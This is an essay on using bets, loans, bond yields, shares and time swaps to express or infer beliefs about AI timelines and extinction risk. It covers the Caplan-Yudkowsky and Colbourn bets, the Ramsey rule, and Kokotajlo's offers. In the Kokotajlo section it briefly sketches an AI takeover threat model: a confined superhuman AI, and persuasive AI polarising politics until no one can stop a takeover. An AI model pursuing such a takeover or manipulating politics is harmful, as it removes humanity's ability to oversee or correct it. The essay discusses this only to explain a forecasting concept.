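### Arrival and catastrophe in one price

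The probability in the formula combines two beliefs: that dangerous AI will arrive before the deadline, and that it will kill everyone by then if it does. Three invented people show how they interact:

| | Arrival before the deadline | Extinction by the deadline, if it arrives | Extinction by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early dates, low risk | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Late dates, high risk | 10% | 90% | 9% |
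| Early dates, high risk | 70% | 90% | 63% |

The people in the top two rows disagree by 60 percentage points about arrival, but both should take the optimist's side at any of the break-even prices above, so these bets are a poor way to test a timeline. A person who expects AGI very soon but thinks it will probably go well should bet on the same side as Caplan, who scoffs at the idea of extinction by AI.

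Colbourn told Grilo that AGI was up to five years away and carried roughly a 90% chance of doom. At that risk, to reach a 46% chance of extinction by the end of 2027, Colbourn had to give AGI at least a 51% chance of arriving in time to kill everyone by then. According to Grilo, Colbourn's median date for extinction was slightly after the deadline, so Colbourn was close to break-even. Colbourn said he would have preferred a five-year deadline but made an exception to get the first bet of this kind done.

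Someone can also be very worried and still belong on the optimist's side of the bet. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) discusses whether such a risk makes a pension pointless. A 10% chance of everyone dying is horrifying, but it is far below 35%. One reader who described themselves as concerned about AI offered to bet up to $10,000 against Colbourn.

An older bet comes closer to separating the two beliefs. In the comments under Caplan's 2017 announcement, a reader said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. Yudkowsky owes him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds superintelligent AI that does not share human goals and the world survives. Ignoring interest, they break even if that combination has a 1% chance. The reader was certain that any superintelligent AI would have the wrong goals and that the world would survive it, so he was betting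 only on whether it would arrive. Yudkowsky could expect such an AI to arrive and still think he would almost certainly never have to pay.

### Setting money aside for the repayment

A pessimist who intends to keep the promise must be able to repay. To be sure of having $200 in real terms after 13 years at 2%, Yudkowsky would have had to set aside $155 on the day he received $100. He would then have $55 less to spend before the end of the world than if he had refused the bet. Several readers of Grilo's post raised this objection against Colbourn. One argued that the pessimist gains only from what he manages to spend, not from a larger bank balance. Another wrote that no beliefs could make the bet rational.

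The objection is strongest against someone who is certain of extinction. Colbourn gave himself about a 50% chance of surviving the next five years and planned to keep about half his wealth for the long term anyway, so he could cover the debt from those savings. He also expected his risky investments to more than double if the world survived. A person with a steady salary could spend the money at once and repay it from later earnings.

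Colbourn also wanted the money early because he thought €10,000 would do far more good at PauseAI in 2024, when it might help to prevent the catastrophe, than €20,000 would in 2028. The bet could therefore make sense for him even at odds that would be poor for someone who only wanted to spend the money on themselves. This also makes the odds weaker evidence of how likely he thought extinction was.

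### A loan from a bank

If AI kills everyone, nobody repays bank loans either. A pessimist choosing between a loan and a prepaid bet of the same length should therefore take whichever has the smaller repayment, however likely extinction is. The economist Scott Sumner made this point in a comment on Caplan's announcement, asking whether he would have to pay back his mortgage if the world ended. He thought that without the value of going on record publicly, the bet was just a loan.

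Another economist, Robin Hanson, had raised much the same objection to Yudkowsky's gold market in 2007. He said it would only reveal interest rates, which depend on people's patience as well as their beliefs about the future. Yudkowsky later conceded that Hanson was right. It is hard to infer AI timelines from the bond market for the same reason.

If Yudkowsky had borrowed $100 for 13 years at 6%, he would have owed $213 in 2030. Under the bet, he will owe $200 adjusted for inflation, which comes to $294 if inflation averages 3%.

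Colbourn's terms were worse. A reader estimated that Colbourn could borrow €10,000 and pay back about €15,000 after four years. Colbourn replied that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income, and that the loans he could get, secured on cryptocurrency, cost about 10% a year and might go above 15%. But even at 15%, he would have owed about €16,700 when the bet fell due, while the bet required him to pay €20,000 plus inflation. Unlike the bet, though, those loans would have put his collateral at risk.

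He said he bet mainly to show publicly how seriously he took the danger, so he would rather have bet against someone hostile to AI safety than against Grilo, who had given 78% of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety. Kokotajlo has turned down prepaid money bets partly because borrowing is cheaper.

### Trusting the pessimist to pay

A person who expects the world to end soon is a risky borrower. As one comment in *Betting on bad futures* puts it, believing in doom next year is evidence that a person can't be trusted with a loan. The risk can also grow during the bet, since someone who becomes more frightened may spend everything. If the pessimist has a probability d of failing to pay even though the world survives, the optimist should accept only when

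p < 1 − (1 + r)^T / (2 × (1 − d))

If d, the chance that the pessimist doesn't repay, is 20% in the bet between Caplan and Colbourn, the optimist should accept only if they put the probability of extinction at 33% or lower, rather than 46% or lower. A pessimist who fully intends to repay still needs to put it at 46% or higher. An optimist at 40% and a pessimist at 50% could therefore bet if the optimist trusted the pessimist completely, but not if d is 20%.

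Jones suggested that repaying $2 for each dollar should be enough if the pessimist could offer collateral, and perhaps $4 without it. Collateral was hard to arrange. Colbourn was willing to bet up to $250,000 and to sell a rental house if he lost, but he had heard that a contract using the house as security would probably not be enforceable. An escrow account needs a trusted holder, and an automated cryptocurrency contract must hold far more than the debt in case prices crash. Both also lock up money that the pessimist wants to use now.

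Colbourn preferred to rely on his reputation, which he valued more than the amounts at stake. One reader thought someone nearly certain of doom should break such a promise and spend the money on preventing it. Colbourn replied that the danger existed because people had sacrificed the common good for short-term gain. Grilo trusted Colbourn partly because of his altruistic motive, and allowed for a 10% shortfall in what he expected to receive. The debt is due in January 2028.

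### Small stakes and bad motives

We can infer almost nothing about Yudkowsky's real estimate in 2017 from the 35% break-even. In the comments, he explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars the year before, one on a Go match between a computer program and a human champion and the other on Donald Trump's election. Caplan had won every public bet he had made. Yudkowsky jokingly proposed to exploit that record by having Caplan bet on the world's survival, and the terms required Caplan to mention the plan. Yudkowsky stressed that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the date.

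Another reader complained that $100 was trivial compared with what either man would earn by 2030. Colbourn's €10,000 is harder to dismiss as trivial, but his bet also had publicity value. A reader of Grilo's post thought it slightly bad to present a bet as a statement of belief when the bettor expected to lose money but thought the attention would make up for it.

Caplan argues that pessimists don't act as if they take their own view seriously. If they did, he thinks, they would obviously borrow massively to enjoy the final years, and he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. The argument works better for small loans than for large ones. Someone who sees a 30% chance of extinction by the end of 2029, and can borrow at a real rate of 6%, expects to repay on average only about 87 cents for each dollar borrowed in April 2026. But they also see a 70% chance of still being alive and in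 debt. Borrowing massively could ruin the life they think they will probably have, and they may not find a lender.

### Newer designs

In March 2025 a donor who posts as Bruce made a version of the bet with Colbourn that addresses some of the payment problems. Bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, and Colbourn promised to pay $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. Each payment is due only if more than a billion biological humans are alive at the time, so a disaster could cancel the debt even if some people survived. They wrote the agreement as a conditional gift, using a legal template that Bruce published for others, though Bruce warned that it did not guarantee enforcement. With instalments, the optimist also finds out sooner whether the pessimist will pay.

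Colbourn owes one and a half times the donation here instead of double. At a 2% interest rate, the break-even probability of catastrophe is about 30% if all the danger comes before July 2026, because both payments would then be lost, and about 53% if it all comes between the two payments. Bruce also suggested fixing repayments in units of a share index, which would reduce the argument over what the optimist could have earned elsewhere.

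Grilo tried a different repair in *Experts AI timelines are longer than you have been told* (2025). He offered to bet $10,000 at even odds that superintelligent AI would not arrive by the end of 2028, with no payment in advance. A reader objected that most people with short timelines expect such AI to be very bad news, so their winnings might be worthless. Grilo was willing to move the deadline later to compensate. If a bettor has a 60% chance of winning by the new date, and the loser would then pay with a probability of 80%, the expected gain per dollar staked is

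0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.08

That is $800 on a $10,000 bet. In general, a bettor whose chance of being paid after winning is c needs a chance of winning above 1 / (1 + c). The threshold is 56% when c is 80%, and 91% when c is 10%. As Grilo acknowledged, no date works for someone pessimistic enough about payment.

The reader who objected wanted the money first. He would have refused to repay double after four years, but said he would start considering the bet if he had to repay one and a half times the amount. At a 2% interest rate, that change lowers the break-even probability of extinction within four years from 46% to 28%.

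Grilo was also offered a prepaid bet on a milestone. He would pay $50,000 up front and get $75,000 back if AI could not do the work of a typical senior software engineer by 2031. At the 4.5% interest rate used in the offer, he would break even if the chance of AI reaching the milestone were about 15%. The bet would test a timeline without also depending on the chance of extinction, and the milestone could arrive while people still had time to influence what happened next. Grilo declined because $50,000 was a large part of his savings and he too expected AI to automate most software engineering by then.

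A pessimist can also bet that governments will act. Suppose someone gives a moratorium on new data centres a 10% chance and expects to live much longer if it passes. To that person, a dollar might keep its full value if the moratorium passes but only 40% of it if the moratorium fails, for an expected value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. A ticket that pays $100 if the moratorium passes is then worth buying at any price up to 10 / 0.46, or about $22. The buyer can find sellers who have no opinion about AI. Anyone who reads the $22 price as a 22% chance of a moratorium will be badly misled, because the buyer puts the chance at 10%. The calculation changes if the buyer wants the winnings for safety work, since that money might be most useful if the moratorium narrowly fails.

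## Interest rates and shares as bets on arrival dates

Anyone can trade bonds or shares without having to find someone to bet against or negotiate terms. In January 2023, the economics researchers Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a forum post that bond prices reflect when investors expect transformative AI. If investors expected it soon, long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would be high, but at the time they were low. The researchers concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly wrong and people who expected it sooner could profit.

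The argument applies to both good and bad outcomes. People have less reason to save today if they expect to be far richer in ten years, or if they expect to be dead by then. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates.

### The formula and a worked case

Economists call the underlying formula the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + δ + γg

- r is the real interest rate per year.
- ρ is impatience, or how much people prefer spending now to spending the same amount a year later.
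- δ is the yearly chance of human extinction.
- g is the expected yearly growth of consumption per person.
- γ measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, which economists call log utility, someone twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) includes δ in ρ, but the result is the same. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

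Nobody is certain of 30% growth, so a realistic example needs probabilities. In one such example, a bond pays one dollar, adjusted for inflation, in ten years. Investors see a 50% chance that growth stays at 2% a year and a 50% chance that it jumps to 12% after year five.

1. If growth stays at 2%, consumption after ten years is 1.22 times today's level. If it jumps, consumption is 1.95 times today's level.
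2. With log utility, the future dollar is worth 1 / 1.22 = 0.82 of a dollar today in the first case and 1 / 1.95 = 0.51 in the second. The average is 0.67.
3. Ten years of impatience at 1% reduce that to 0.60, which is the price of the bond.
4. Turning 60 cents into a dollar over ten years takes a return of 5.2% a year.

Without the chance of a jump, the bond would cost 74 cents and return 3.0%, so that chance raises the real rate by about 2.2 percentage points. Averaging the growth rates first would have given a rise of nearly 2.5 points. The actual rise is smaller because people value the dollar most when growth is slow, so the slow-growth case counts for more.

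| What investors believe about the next ten years | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| Growth stays at 2% | 3.0% |
| 50% chance that growth jumps to 12% after year five | 5.2% |
| 20% chance of extinction, otherwise 2% growth | 5.3% |
| 50% chance of extinction, otherwise 2% growth | 10.4% |
| Growth of 30% every year, for certain | 31% |

A 20% chance of extinction raises interest rates about as much as a 50% chance of the growth jump, because a bond is worthless after extinction but still worth something to people who have become rich. The effect is weaker on longer bonds because the same loss is spread over more years. A 50% chance of extinction during a bond's life adds about 7.4 percentage points to a ten-year rate but only 2.4 to a 30-year rate.

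### What current yields imply

Yields on TIPS, US Treasury bonds whose payments rise with inflation, directly measure real interest rates. The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). This almost exactly matches the first row of the table. Taken literally, it means investors see hardly any chance of either explosive growth or extinction by 2036.

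But the first row is not accurate enough to support that conclusion. The 30-year real yield rose from −0.44% in November 2021 (Multpl, *30 Year Real Interest Rate*, 2026) to 3.05% in mid-July 2026 (Advisor Perspectives, *3% Real TIPS Yields*, 2026). That rise of about 3.5 points in under five years is larger than the 2.2 points in the worked case.

The estimate therefore depends heavily on the baseline, meaning the yield investors would demand without AI. The ten-year real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022. If that is the right baseline and AI explains the whole rise since then, the worked case implies that investors now give the growth jump about a one in three chance. If the right baseline is 3%, it implies that they give the jump almost no chance.

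Some of the recent rise has other causes. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that ten-year yields have risen since February mostly because real yields have, which would have to be true if AI were the cause. However, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (TipsWatch, 2026) attributes this year's higher real yields mostly to an inflation shock. Real yields were also higher long before investors had any reason to think about AI model releases, with thirty-year TIPS reaching 4.40% at some point between 1998 and 2001.

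### Does expected growth raise real rates?

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using professional forecasters' ten-year expectations for 89 countries. When forecasters raised their growth expectations by one percentage point, the real interest rate rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1 point. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in rates.

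Half a point is also only half what log utility predicts. If we set γ to 0.5 in the worked case, the real rate rises by 1.1 points instead of 2.2, which would be even harder to detect. No country in the data expected anything like 30% growth, so applying these estimates to transformative AI is a big extrapolation.

No comparable test exists for extinction, so Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

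People who fear doom may still plan for survival, since their plans only matter if they survive. The formula already allows for this. Savings with an 80% chance of being useful are worth 80% as much as savings that are certain to be useful, so people should save less but not stop saving.

A more serious objection is that faster growth might not raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth mainly brings new goods that people badly want, such as treatments for ageing, an extra dollar could be as valuable to a rich person in 2040 as to a poorer one today. People would then keep saving, and rates would stay low. The same could happen if people care mostly about how their consumption compares with others'. Chow and colleagues accept both exceptions, though neither would stop a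 risk of extinction from raising rates.

### Bond yields around AI model releases

If the theory is right, signs of faster AI progress should push real rates up. But *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that US bond yields fell when companies released new models.

The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They followed yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it. On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for weeks. Much of the fall came before the release, possibly because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

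To separate good news about progress from bad, researchers checked whether Metaculus users' median date for general AI moved earlier or later around each AI release. It moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17 but did not change significantly around the other 13.

Other news also moved bond markets in those years, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates. Falls as large as those around the 17 faster-than-expected releases would occur by chance about 4% of the time, or 0.7% with a shorter window of 15 days on each side. A stricter test, which kept the release dates but shifted the yield data in time, gave 12% and 3% respectively. The pattern also held when they dropped any single release, including GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank's collapse had moved bond prices for reasons unrelated to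 AI.

A harder problem is that the windows overlap. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, but the whole period had only about 800, so a typical day falls in more than two windows. The statistical method can fully separate the releases' effects only if yields respond to each release in the same way. Still, Andrews and Farboodi found falling yields in an earlier version limited to releases from 2023 and 2024, and they found the same result after adding releases from 2025.

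The Ramsey rule gives strange explanations for these falls. With γ at 2, each release would have lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or 1.5 points across all 30 releases. It is hard to believe that three years of better AI persuaded investors that most of a normal 2% growth rate would disappear. Alternatively, each release could have lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points, or 2.9 points in total. That would require investors to have started out very worried or very hopeful and to have changed their minds as AI improved.

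Andrews and Farboodi also have evidence that extreme outcomes are not the whole explanation. Extinction would make ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect the ratio of their prices. Around the releases, that ratio moved for bonds with maturities of nine years or longer, though the change was only marginally significant.

### Why good news about AI might lower yields

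Three other explanations could account for falling yields even if investors expect faster growth. The first depends on who gets rich. Chow and colleagues argued in 2023 that unequal gains would not matter much, because wealthy investors have the most influence on prices and would want to spend more now. The economist Caleb Maresca reaches the opposite conclusion in a model where AI enriches people who own shares, while the people who set the price of safe bonds miss out and may see their wages fall, so they want to save more. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe rate falls to near zero.

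A year earlier, Maresca (2025) had published a different model, in which households race to accumulate wealth before transformative AI arrives and interest rates rise well in advance. The same economist has derived both a rise and a fall in rates from reasonable assumptions, so the direction is far from settled.

The second explanation is that AI makes rich households richer, and they save a larger share of their money than other people do. Their extra savings push rates down even if everyone expects to consume more.

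The third explanation is about the US government's debts. Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would improve public finances and make Treasury bonds safer, so investors would accept lower yields. If so, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in its price, which counts against this explanation without ruling it out.

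The type of model may also matter. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models, which a company keeps under its control, and rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. This would fit the first explanation if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but it tests that idea only indirectly.

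Companies' spending suggests more optimism about growth than bond yields do. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer from the largest US technology firms' investment and industry forecasts that growth will be high, though with great uncertainty. Technology executives and bond investors may disagree about AI, but if any of the three explanations above is right, bond yields would be low even if the two groups agreed.

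### Borrowing and shorting bonds

Someone who expects transformative AI around 2032 and trusts the original argument can borrow at a fixed rate now or short long-term bonds. Chow and colleagues suggested that philanthropists who wanted to fund AI safety work borrow this way. Shorting a bond means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later, at a lower price if yields have risen. Chow and colleagues estimated that if investors were wrong about AI, there was easily $1 trillion to be made in the US Treasury market alone.

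In the worked example, the bond's price falls from 74 to 60 cents when other investors come to believe in a 50% chance of the growth jump, so the short seller gains about 19%. Short sellers can gain more on longer bonds. If yields rise from 3% to 4%, a bond that makes a single payment at maturity loses 9% of its value if it has ten years left and 25% if it has 30.

The short position has done well since the post appeared. The 30-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.973% at an auction in August 2026. A 30-year inflation-protected bond, again with a single payment at the end, would have lost about a quarter of its real value. But if an inflation shock caused much of the rise, the short sellers were partly lucky, and their profit is poor evidence for early timelines. Borrowing is also less of a bargain now that the ten-year real rate has almost doubled.

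The short seller benefits from being right about AI only if other investors change their minds while money is still useful. If they do so three years before transformative AI arrives, the seller has time to spend the gains, but if they wait until it arrives, the gains may have lost much of their value, for the reasons given in the section on extinction bets.

The wait can be long. In March 2026, more than three years after the post, Halperin was still discussing in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) why interest rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

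Holding a short position in bonds currently costs a large investor little. The short seller pays the bond's yield but earns short-term interest on the proceeds, and in early December ten-year Treasury bonds yielded only 0.21 percentage points more than two-year ones. The bigger danger is that yields fall for reasons unrelated to AI. The 30-year real yield averaged 0.7% in 2022. If it fell from 3% back to 1%, the price of the 30-year bond would rise by 80%, and a short seller who could not put up more collateral would have to close the position at a loss, possibly shortly before their forecast proved correct.

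If Andrews and Farboodi's pattern continues, shorting bonds would also tend to lose money when AI progresses faster than expected. PIMCO, a large bond investor, cites their work to argue that AI may lower real rates over the medium term even if it eventually raises growth. Someone who shorts bonds because they expect transformative AI early is therefore betting against a professional investor who may agree with them about AI.

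### Buying AI shares

Shares in AI companies look like a more direct bet, but faster growth does not necessarily make shares more valuable. A standard formula values a share at D / (r − g), where D is next year's dividend and dividends grow at the rate g forever. If we leave out extinction and take r from the Ramsey rule, the price becomes

D / (ρ + (γ − 1)g)

With log utility (γ = 1), growth doesn't affect share prices, because the higher interest rate cancels the benefit of faster dividend growth. If γ is 2 and ρ is 1%, a permanent rise in growth from 2% to 12% cuts the price from 33 times the dividend to about 8 times. Share prices rise with growth only if γ is below 1, and most of Chow and colleagues' estimates suggest that it is.

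This applies to the market as a whole, and AI companies could still do well if their profits grow much faster than the economy. But the company that builds transformative AI may not be listed on a stock exchange, the government may take it over, or it may have promised to give away profits above some limit. If humanity went extinct, the company's shares would be worth nothing.

We can also learn little about arrival dates from rising AI share prices. Suppose investors expect a chipmaker's profits to triple in ten years. They might expect AI to replace most office workers by then, or to become very profitable software while AGI remains decades away. The shares would go up in either case. Andrews and Farboodi compared releases that brought the Metaculus date forward with those that pushed it back, and found no clear difference in the S&P 500 share index or in Nvidia's shares, even though several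 leading AI companies use Nvidia's chips. Volatility could hide a modest effect, but these results give no support for inferring timelines from share prices.

AI shares suit someone who expects transformative AI soon, thinks it will go well and expects money to remain useful afterwards. They also make sense in Maresca's 2026 model, where the extra return on shares over safe bonds grows from 6% to more than 20% a year. In that model, someone who expects transformative AI early should buy shares and would gain nothing by shorting bonds.

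### Should people worried about AI short the market?

The economist Tyler Cowen argues that people who fear an AI catastrophe should short the stock market. If they really believe disaster is likely, he says, the short would be a hedge rather than a gamble, because it would pay out when the rest of their lives was going badly. He suspects that many of them have not thought this through.

The usual reply, that nobody can collect after extinction, holds for a sudden catastrophe but not for a slower one. Shares might crash after a serious AI accident or the first signs of a conflict, years before anyone lost the ability to spend money. A short seller could then live on the profits or use them to fund work on preventing something worse.

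But shares may rise before they crash, or never crash at all. Many people who worry about AI expect it to be extremely profitable, and think those profits will drive companies into a dangerous race. Suppose someone shorts $100 of shares, which rise by 25% a year for three years and then fall by half. At the peak the shares are worth $195, so the short seller is down $95 and may have been forced to close the position. Because the crash came only after three years of gains, a short seller who held on would buy the shares back for $98 and make just $2, before paying dividends and fees.

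Shorting shares is also a poor way to bet on when transformative AI will arrive. It pays only if AI causes serious trouble, investors notice, and there is still time to spend the money. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 and thinks it will go well should buy shares instead.

Others expect great upheaval but don't know which way shares will move. They can buy options that gain from large movements in either direction, but options expire and replacing them is expensive. One fund that bets on share prices becoming more volatile lost about 90% of its value in around five years. Even the Covid crash in 2020 only brought it back to its level about three and a half years earlier. If an AI upheaval had a similar effect, someone who bought the fund today would probably lose money unless the upheaval came before the middle of 2030.

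## Kokotajlo's offers to trade money and working time

In November 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo wanted to bet on AI timelines for something other than money. He was about 50% confident that a point of no return would come by 2030, and he thought most people in AI safety took such early dates much less seriously than he did. On 7 November, in *How can I bet on short timelines?* (2020), he asked LessWrong readers how he could usefully bet on this difference. The answers mildly disappointed him, so three weeks later he put forward some offers of his own in *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* (2020).

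### Why he did not want money

Kokotajlo uses "point of no return" to mean the day when people working to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their ability to do so. It could come years before an AI takes over. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, he imagines a laboratory that keeps a superhuman AI confined and has no idea how to make it safe. Other developers are about to build their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. Even if an AI then needed years to conquer the world, it would already be too late to stop it. Much weaker AI could have the same effect if it was persuasive enough to make politics too tribal for governments to take the risk seriously.

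Kokotajlo valued money for what it could do before that day, so a bet that paid out afterwards was worth almost nothing to him at any odds. When a reader asked whether he would still want money for himself and his family if the decline was slow, he replied that he would probably get by, since he was unlikely to have spent everything.

Taking the money in advance would solve that problem, but Kokotajlo could borrow more cheaply. When a reader suggested that he take $100 and repay $1,000 in 2035, he answered that with a low-interest loan he would repay about $130. Over 15 years, the interest rates would be about 17% and 2% a year. He later wrote that he had made several prepaid bets anyway, for about $1,000 in total, to prove that he was serious, though he did not think they were rational. He had also left his family's student loans unpaid and bought a car on credit, which made more sense on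 his view.

In October 2020, under *Betting Thread* (Amandango, 2020), Kokotajlo offered to bet on his timelines for small stakes. But he also worried that people who bet on later dates would become more reluctant to change their minds, and thought the same could happen to him. That would work against his main aim, which was to get his colleagues to reconsider.

Kokotajlo already had enough money to continue his research, and only a very large sum would have let him do much more. One reader suggested that Nvidia, then worth about $360 billion, might become the world's most valuable company within ten years, but found it hard to give this more than a 15% chance. Kokotajlo replied that he would like to hear of any way to multiply his savings by ten. Nvidia became the most valuable company in 2024, and by the end of 2025 it was worth more than ten times as much as when he replied.

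Kokotajlo said he needed a better idea of what had to be done and more people doing it. He doubted that money could buy either. He had heard that hiring does more harm than good unless the new person is very capable and shares the employer's goals. Plenty of such people existed, but he thought most of them were working on other things because they expected transformative AI later than he did.

Andy Jones, another reader, advised Kokotajlo to approach charitable funders, who would want a plan for reducing the risk as well as a forecast. If he could not convince them, Jones wrote, the plan probably needed more work. This was sensible advice, but Kokotajlo was offering the trades partly to get a good plan.

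### Paying for credit and conversation

Kokotajlo's first idea was to pay someone with later timelines to promise that, if they moved substantially towards his view, they would publicly admit that he had been right and give him a platform. He recognized that the other person would decide whether he had been right, and would have a reason to decide that he hadn't.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher with later timelines, was willing to accept, but said he would like to think he would give Kokotajlo the credit anyway. Kokotajlo agreed that the offer made sense only for people who would do it properly if paid but not otherwise, "perhaps a narrow band". If he paid $1,000 to someone with a 30% chance of coming round to his view, who would admit it without payment nine times out of ten, the money would make a difference in only 3% of cases. Each extra admission would therefore cost about $33,000.

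He also offered to pay for a recorded two-hour conversation about timelines, with the right to a second one later. He hoped the conversation would bring the other person to agree with him sooner, and he might learn something too. Alternatively, he could challenge people to a public debate and try to persuade the audience.

Shah did not expect either of them to change his mind. In his experience, people rarely behaved very differently after such conversations, even when they said they had been persuaded, and reading did more to change views. He would sell an hour of his time for $1,000 even if the hour achieved nothing, so the full four hours would cost at most $4,000, or perhaps twice that over the next month or two, while he was busy. He thought AI safety researchers should understand each other's positions, and would probably talk for free if Kokotajlo had no other way to understand his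 position.

Kokotajlo said he might pay $4,000, especially if he could count it towards his donations for the year. Shah would not commit to donating it. Neel Nanda, who was also sceptical of early dates, offered to have the kind of conversation Kokotajlo had offered to pay for, but for free, and Kokotajlo accepted. Another sceptic wanted to read more before talking but listed three doubts about AGI and its dangers, and Kokotajlo answered them in the comments.

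Later evidence mostly supports Shah's low expectations. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an eight-week project in 2023 with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31 hours. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement.

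Four hours of conversation would therefore probably achieve little between people that far apart. Kokotajlo and Shah may have been closer, since Kokotajlo thought they both held views like Ajeya Cotra's, and a year or two earlier his median had been 20 to 25 years away, near what he took Shah's to be. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that both groups would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. A public admission from one respected researcher might therefore influence others, which favors paying for credit.

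In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered much larger sums to anyone who could change its views on AI. Its prizes for work on its assumptions ranged from $15,000 to $1.5 million, including $1.5 million for moving its probability of AGI by 2043 below 3% or above 75%. A prize for good arguments avoids paying people who merely agree to listen. But FTX went bankrupt and the fund's team resigned, leaving entrants little hope of being paid.

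### When a swap of working time suits both people

Kokotajlo's most ambitious offer was to trade working time instead of money. Someone with later timelines would spend a fixed share of their working hours for five years on projects he chose. He would then spend the same share of his hours on projects they chose for the rest of his life. He suspected this was too much to ask, except of someone he already got along with and whose work he respected.

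Shah refused. His 50% confidence interval was that his work would have 10 to 100 times less impact if the research didn't excite him, even if the person choosing it shared his timelines. He was similarly pessimistic about how Kokotajlo would do on topics Shah chose. Another researcher was more open to the idea but did not want to risk five years on uninteresting work. Kokotajlo accepted the criticism.

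A forum user called Linch pointed out that, where funding is tight, betting on early timelines is just one case of preferring money now to money later more strongly than other people do. Linch suggested borrowing against future income, perhaps from others in effective altruism if banks wouldn't lend. Kokotajlo repeated that he wanted knowledge and help, not money. But Linch's comparison between now and later also applies to working hours, and it shows why they are harder to trade than money.

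Suppose Erin expects AI early and Liam expects it late. Liam works for Erin for an hour now, and Erin repays him with k hours of work later. Three other quantities matter:

- c is the share of their effectiveness that each keeps when working on the other's priorities.
- E is the number of later hours that Erin considers as valuable as one hour now.
- L is Liam's figure for the same comparison.

To keep the calculation simple, assume that each sees no value in the other's projects. Erin receives work worth c × E of her later hours and gives up k of them, so she gains if k is less than cE. Liam gives up an hour worth L later hours and receives work worth c × k, so he gains if k is more than L/c. An exchange rate that suits both exists only if L/c is less than cE, which means

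E / L > 1 / c²

The square appears because both people lose effectiveness, Liam when he works for Erin and Erin when she repays him.

| Share of effectiveness kept | How many times larger Erin's figure must be than Liam's |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 1 |
| 80% | More than 1.6 |
| 50% | More than 4 |
| 10% | More than 100 |
| 1% | More than 10,000 |

Shah's estimate of 10 to 100 times less impact matches the bottom two rows. A loan matches the top row, because a dollar buys the same amount whoever spends it, so any difference in how two people value now and later is enough for a deal. If Erin repaid Liam in money instead of work, only Liam would lose effectiveness, and the threshold would fall to 1/c, which is 2 when c is 50%.

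A swap is harder between people who see some value in each other's projects, because each has less to gain by redirecting the other. If Erin and Liam each thought the other's projects were a fifth as valuable as their own, the required ratio at 50% effectiveness would rise from 4 to 9.

A large disagreement about dates may not produce a large ratio. Suppose Erin and Liam both think an hour's work is equally useful at any time before the point of no return and useless afterwards. Erin thinks an average later hour has a 30% chance of coming before that point, and Liam thinks it has a 90% chance. Then E is 1 / 0.3 = 3.3 and L is 1 / 0.9 = 1.1, so the ratio is 3. They can agree on a swap only if each keeps more than 58% of their effectiveness.

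The rate Kokotajlo proposed could also have been bad for him. If he had 30 working years left after the first five, he would have worked six hours in return for every hour he received. Even if both people kept 80% of their effectiveness, he would have gained only if he valued an hour now at more than 7.5 later hours, over twice Erin's figure. He argued that people have more influence over early scenarios, which would raise the value he put on an hour now, though perhaps not to 7.5 later hours. At the same 80%, Erin and Liam would both gain by trading two later hours for one hour now.

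### Getting the later work done

If the point of no return comes within five years, Kokotajlo's remaining work is useless to everyone. Otherwise, the swap leaves him owing decades of work to someone who has already done their part and can't withhold anything to make him do his.

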